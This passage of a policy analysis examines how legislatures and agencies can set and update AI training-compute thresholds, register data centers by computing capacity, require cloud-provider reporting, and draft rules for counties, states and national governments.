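Article 51 of the EU AI Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold when advances such as better algorithms or more efficient chips make that necessary. The Act has no formula for updating the number automatically. The Commission changes it by delegated act, under authority from the EU's legislators. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. A developer could challenge the new number in the EU's courts, but the Act expressly lets the Commission change it, so the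 dispute would mostly concern the Commission's reasons. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the number to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The higher number would remove the presumption of systemic risk from nearly every model on Epoch's mid-2025 list.

California's Department of Technology must complete its first review by January 1, 2027, and consider "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards." If it recommends a new number, the legislature could pass a bill in 2027. The bill would normally take effect in January 2028, but could take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote.

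New legislation is the safest method in court, but it is politically risky. When New York reopened the RAISE Act in 2026, the law lost its clause on distilled models and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. A legislator who wants only to change a number may have to defend the whole statute again. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a developer might also challenge a lower state threshold as one of the "new substantive obligations" the act forbids.

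If an agency can set the number, the legislature doesn't have to vote on each change. Arnold and Bernardo identify three obstacles to this: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that the agency will extend the law too far, and the agency may lack expertise. They recommend a fixed schedule of reviews, a well-staffed agency and a purpose clause that limits the agency's power. The clause might let the agency extend the law only to models that are among the most advanced or that substantially increase a named risk. A legislature could also limit the size of each change, for example to a factor of ten, and apply the new number only to training runs that start at least six months after the change.

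Executive orders are faster still. Governor Hochul could replace New York's 50-megawatt threshold in a day, and so could a later governor, but a new order would raise the same doubts about the governor's authority as the current one.

An automatic formula removes the delay but adds other problems. Suppose a statute multiplied its 10^26 threshold by five every year, but growth in the largest training runs slowed to 3.6 times a year. After three years, the threshold would be 2.7 times too high relative to those runs. A formula could instead follow the largest run, for example by covering any model above a tenth of its size. But developers keep those figures secret, so a company might not know whether the law covered it. If the statute relied on a private group's estimates, a challenger could argue that the legislature had delegated its power to that group. Neither formula would account for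 better algorithms, so both would raise the threshold even as dangerous capabilities required less compute.

A falling megawatt limit would be harder to administer, because buildings take longer to plan than training runs. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. A limit that dropped every January could make a project unlawful before it opened, and the owner would have a strong claim to finish under the old rule. The statute could avoid this by fixing each project's limit on the day the developer files a complete application.

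## Combining the two: registering facilities by computing capacity

A 20-megawatt limit allows more computing with each new generation of chips. A legislature can avoid that problem by regulating data centers according to how fast they can compute, in operations per second (FLOP/s). Such a threshold still applies to a facility, but it is based on the facility's capacity to train models instead of its demand for power. The main American proposals of this kind required registration and did not restrict construction.

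### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The reports had to give each cluster's location and total computing power, according to the text in the Federal Register (2023). Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

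- Its machines were together in a single data center.
- A network faster than 100 gigabits a second connected them.
- They had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second for training AI.

Chips that train one model must constantly exchange results, so the network condition excludes a building of servers that work separately. The maximum speed is easy to check because it is the number of chips multiplied by the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Nobody has to estimate utilization or decide whether synthetic data counts.

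In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent definition (Federal Register, 2024). It raised the required network speed to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the single-site condition, so linked campuses could count as one cluster. For example, a 45-megawatt campus could hold about 18,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which together would reach a 16-bit speed of 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Two such campuses would exceed 10^20 FLOP/s combined. Biden's order would have covered neither, while the proposed Commerce rule would have covered both if the link between them was fast enough.

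The proposed rule also settled two details of how to calculate a cluster's speed, each of which could change the result by a factor of two. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Speeds are given "without sparsity", because chipmakers often advertise a doubled figure for calculations that skip zeros.

The rule would have required companies to tell the Commerce Department every quarter about computing clusters and large training runs they planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's questions within 30 days. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as not yet final in November 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order two months later.

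### What S. 5616 required

In December 2024 a bipartisan group led by Senator Mitt Romney introduced S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It defined a "covered data center" as a set of machines in one place with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second, "including those connected by" a network faster than 100 gigabits a second. The word "including" is probably a drafting mistake. Read literally, it makes the network an example instead of a condition, so the bill would also cover machines that do not work together. A drafter who copies the definition could fix this by deleting "including".

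The owner of a covered data center had to report only its location and the owner's name. The register would have listed Oracle as the owner of the Stargate campus in Texas, but not OpenAI, which uses the site. It would not have shown the number or type of chips either.

The bill's duties for models were much heavier. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or designed for subjects such as biology, chemistry or hacking. It would therefore have covered a large specialist biology model, which the three state laws would probably miss. Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to run a test designed by a new office in the Commerce Department. The office had 90 days to review the results and could prohibit the release.

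Under the bill, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to 10 years in prison. For other violations, including failure to register a data center, the office could have imposed fines of up to $1 million a day, but it would have had no power to stop a training run. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

### Converting 10^20 FLOP/s into chips and megawatts

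An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 100,000 of them reach the threshold. At 1.4 kilowatts of facility power per chip, they need 140 megawatts. The table repeats the calculation for 8-bit precision and for Rubin chips, using the same assumptions as the earlier conversions.

| Chip and precision | Chips needed for 10^20 FLOP/s | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 100,000 | 140 MW |
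| H100, 8-bit | 50,000 | 70 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 25,000 | 63 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | About 5,700 | 14 MW |

The threshold could therefore apply to a 140-megawatt campus or to a building below the 20-megawatt line in S. 4214, the Sanders moratorium bill. The order, the Commerce rule and S. 5616 do not say which precision to use. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the precision at which the chip runs fastest, which would bring in many more sites than the drafters probably expected. A drafter should specify the fastest precision the chip supports for training, because the compute laws count 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike.

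At 40 percent utilization, a cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s completes 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster half as fast needs 58 days and would not have to register. A register meant to find every site capable of such a run needs a lower threshold, which depends on the longest run a developer would plausibly attempt:

- Register threshold = training threshold ÷ (utilization × longest run in seconds)

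For a law with a training threshold of 10^26 operations, the register would need to start at about 10^19 FLOP/s to cover facilities that could reach the threshold in nine months, the longest run that Epoch AI thinks makes economic sense. That is the capacity of 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or fewer than 600 Rubin chips at 8-bit. For a threshold of 10^25 operations, like the EU's, the register would need to start at 10^18 FLOP/s.

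### What a register adds to a compute rule and a power meter

A regulator enforcing a compute law has to rely on the developer's own figure for training compute. A register gives the regulator a separate upper limit to check that figure against. Suppose a developer reports that its largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations, and the register shows that it had sole use of a 10^20 FLOP/s cluster for 60 days. The cluster could have completed 5.2 × 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 2.1 × 10^26 at 40 percent utilization. The difference gives the regulator a good reason to ask for the cluster's records, though it does not prove that the report is false, since the developer may also have used the cluster to run experiments or serve customers.

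Inspectors can also use a register to find facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an international agreement works only if it controls every place with enough chips to violate it. In their scheme, most existing capacity comes under control when its owners declare it, and inspectors then search for hidden capacity. Most of the eight proposals they compare include a register of chip locations.

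A power meter can't measure a site's computing capacity. A 20-megawatt site could hold 14,000 H100s with a combined speed of 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or 8,000 Rubin chips with ten times that speed at 8-bit precision, and the meter reading would be the same.

An electricity meter is still a useful check on the register. A site that declares 10,000 H100s should draw about 14 megawatts when busy. If it regularly draws 40, it probably has undeclared chips.

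Congress already has a bill for a register based on power. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential business information. Adding chip counts to the form would be little extra work for operators, but the agency would have to protect information it has no other use for.

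### What cloud providers could report

A register of owners does not show who is renting the chips. Biden's order, as published in the Federal Register, therefore required Commerce to propose rules for American cloud providers. A provider would have to report any foreign customer that used its service to train a large model. Foreign companies reselling the service would have to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their addresses, payments and IP addresses.

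S. 5616 would extend identity checks to companies that sell advanced chips. Sellers and cloud providers would have to record a foreign customer's name, its ultimate owners and the place where it would use the product.

Neither text required reports about American customers, so SpaceXAI would not have had to report under either one when Anthropic rented the whole of Colossus 1 from it in 2026. A domestic compute law needs a reporting duty that covers any customer renting more than a certain amount of computing, wherever the customer is based.

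Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which a provider would use its billing records to add up each customer's chip-hours and flag customers as they approached a legal threshold. The provider would not look at customers' data or code.

A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100 chip-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come at about 35 million. A customer who divided the run equally among three providers would use 23 million at each and trigger no warning. Providers would therefore have to report totals below the warning level to the regulator, which could add up the totals for accounts that belong to one owner. The warning level should be set in operations rather than chip-hours, because Rubin chips at 8-bit precision could finish the same run in 4 million chip-hours.

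Current federal policy focuses on foreign customers. The Commerce Department has long held that renting out computing power is not an export. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let the department regulate remote access to controlled chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), but the bill also needs Senate approval. On November 16 Commerce issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, as Lau and colleagues report. Lawmakers are also trying to use the annual defense bill to permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips.

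### How far international proposals differ

Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals specify thresholds. One is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), a plan for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs. The others are a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table gives the H100 equivalents of their speed limits at 16-bit precision.

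| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing begins | Prohibition begins |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 operations, or 16 H100s | 10^24 operations |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not specified | 10^25 operations |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 operations, or 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^27 operations, or 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 operations, or 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^27 operations, or 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |

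The total training compute at which training becomes illegal varies by a factor of 1,000 across the proposals. Aguirre would prohibit clusters at the same computing speed at which Biden's order only required a report.

A speed limit can also be much stricter than the limit on total operations it is paired with. A cluster at the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would need almost eight years to complete 10^27 operations at 40 percent utilization, so the speed limit would stop such a run long before the total limit did. At Aguirre's speed limit, the same run would take about 290 days.

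A lower threshold leaves more margin for algorithms that need less computing power, but it covers far more facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, roughly the size of a site with 10,000 H100s. Above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside, so a regulator would have to find sites of that size through chip sales records instead of satellite images.

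### Objections to a register

Registration would cost companies little if the threshold were high. Commerce estimated in the Federal Register that its rule would affect no more than 15 companies and take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, about the work of two and a half full-time employees. The rule would cover more companies now, since the 96 AI data centers on Epoch AI's list have an average capacity of about 200 megawatts. A lower threshold of 10^19 FLOP/s would also require small cloud companies and universities to file. A legislature could limit their costs by asking them for only a one-page annual form and reserving the detailed questions for the largest sites.

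Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because a list of the country's most powerful clusters, with their tenants and expansion plans, would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive." The law it relied on bars officials from publishing such reports unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defense. S. 5616 required the new office to write its own procedures for protecting companies' information.

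Satellite images and permits already reveal the location and approximate power of most large sites, so much of the list would not be secret. The law could make those two facts public and keep chip counts, tenants and plans confidential. A state would also need to exempt the confidential information from its public-records law, as California does for incident reports.

Scientists could object that a register meant for AI companies would include their supercomputers. Commerce's definition of a company expressly mentioned academic institutions and research centers. Some scientific machines would come close to the order's threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, and more would exceed a threshold of 10^19. The order's threshold is about a hundred times the speed at which a machine counts as "exascale," the current class of leading scientific computers, but scientists measure that speed with 64-bit numbers,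 and the same chips run much faster at the lower precisions used for AI.

Exempting scientific computers from registration would create a loophole, because many of their chips can also train AI models. It would be better to register them and exempt them from further duties as long as they do no large AI training. A university that runs climate simulations would then have to file a form but would not need permission to run them.

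A register regulates a facility and compels a company to disclose information, so it carries the legal risks of both kinds of rule, but in a milder form. Registration does not stop anyone from building, so a developer would have little basis for a takings or vested-rights claim. The disclosures are facts about the company's own equipment, which courts have treated more leniently than predictions about risk.

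Demanding customer records also creates a risk under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. A law that lets officials demand a cloud provider's customer records should give the provider that chance.

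A register may also survive federal preemption better than a law like SB 53. The exemption in Executive Order 14365 for state laws on computing hardware and data centers fits a register of clusters. The June House draft is a greater threat, because a developer could argue that a register of clusters "for training AI" targets model development. A state could reduce that risk by registering all clusters above a set speed, whatever their purpose.

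### Drafting choices for three sponsors

The right combination depends on what the sponsor wants to prevent and what powers the government has. The figures below are illustrative.

| Sponsor | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| County worried about water and bills | 10 megawatts of rated capacity, or 380,000 liters of water a day from any source | Daily water limit, noise limit, public reports |
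| State worried about catastrophic misuse | 10^26 training operations | Safety framework, incident reports, confidential list of clusters used |
| National government that wants to be able to pause training | 10^26 training operations, with a register of clusters from 10^19 FLOP/s | Registration, customer reports, approval before training |

The county doesn't need a threshold in FLOP/s, because its concerns don't depend on chip speed. It could limit each site to 500,000 liters of water on any day. A 50-megawatt site cooled entirely by evaporation would need about 1.8 million liters a day, so its developer would have to remove most of the heat with dry cooling. The county should also require its own reports instead of waiting for Congress, because the federal reporting bill would miss a data center under construction in Vernon, California, whose developer has secured 49.5 megawatts (Saxena,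 2026, *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data*).

A county has little control over electricity bills because state regulators usually set the rates. The county's best course is to ask the state for a law like Oregon's, which makes data centers above 20 megawatts pay their share of costs. Data centers' electricity bills there have risen 30 percent while household power costs have fallen 1.3 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *House passes act to make AI data centers pay for grid upgrades*. A similar federal bill with a threshold of 100 megawatts passed the House in September, but Senate Democrats blocked it. That bill would only require state regulators to consider such a rule.

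The state should start with the definition that California, New York and Illinois share, so that developers do not face conflicting rules. It should also count the operations used to generate private synthetic data, and let an official designate smaller models that prove equally capable. For each covered model, the developer would confidentially list the clusters it used, their chips and precision, and the hours they ran. The duty should fall on the developer, because a register of buildings in the state would miss a model trained in Texas.

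The national government needs the most information and the strongest powers. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that a pause requires hardware controls, a way to trace chips and users, and legal limits, and would fail if any one were missing. Tamper-proof hardware controls are still years away, so for now a government would have to rely on inspectors and cloud providers that can cut off a customer.

The statute must also expressly let an agency stop training. S. 5616 is a poor template for that power because it covered only a model's release. The summary of the Sanders and Casar bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office does not mention a register of clusters. Without one, the bill's new agency would have to find the sites before it could enforce the pause there.

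Quarterly notices like those in the Commerce rule would be too slow to enforce a pause. A cluster at 10^20 FLOP/s could complete three runs of 10^26 operations between notices. If Congress set the threshold at 10^25 operations, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, the same cluster would pass it in about three days. Developers would therefore need approval before starting a run, and cloud providers would have to report large customers' use daily.
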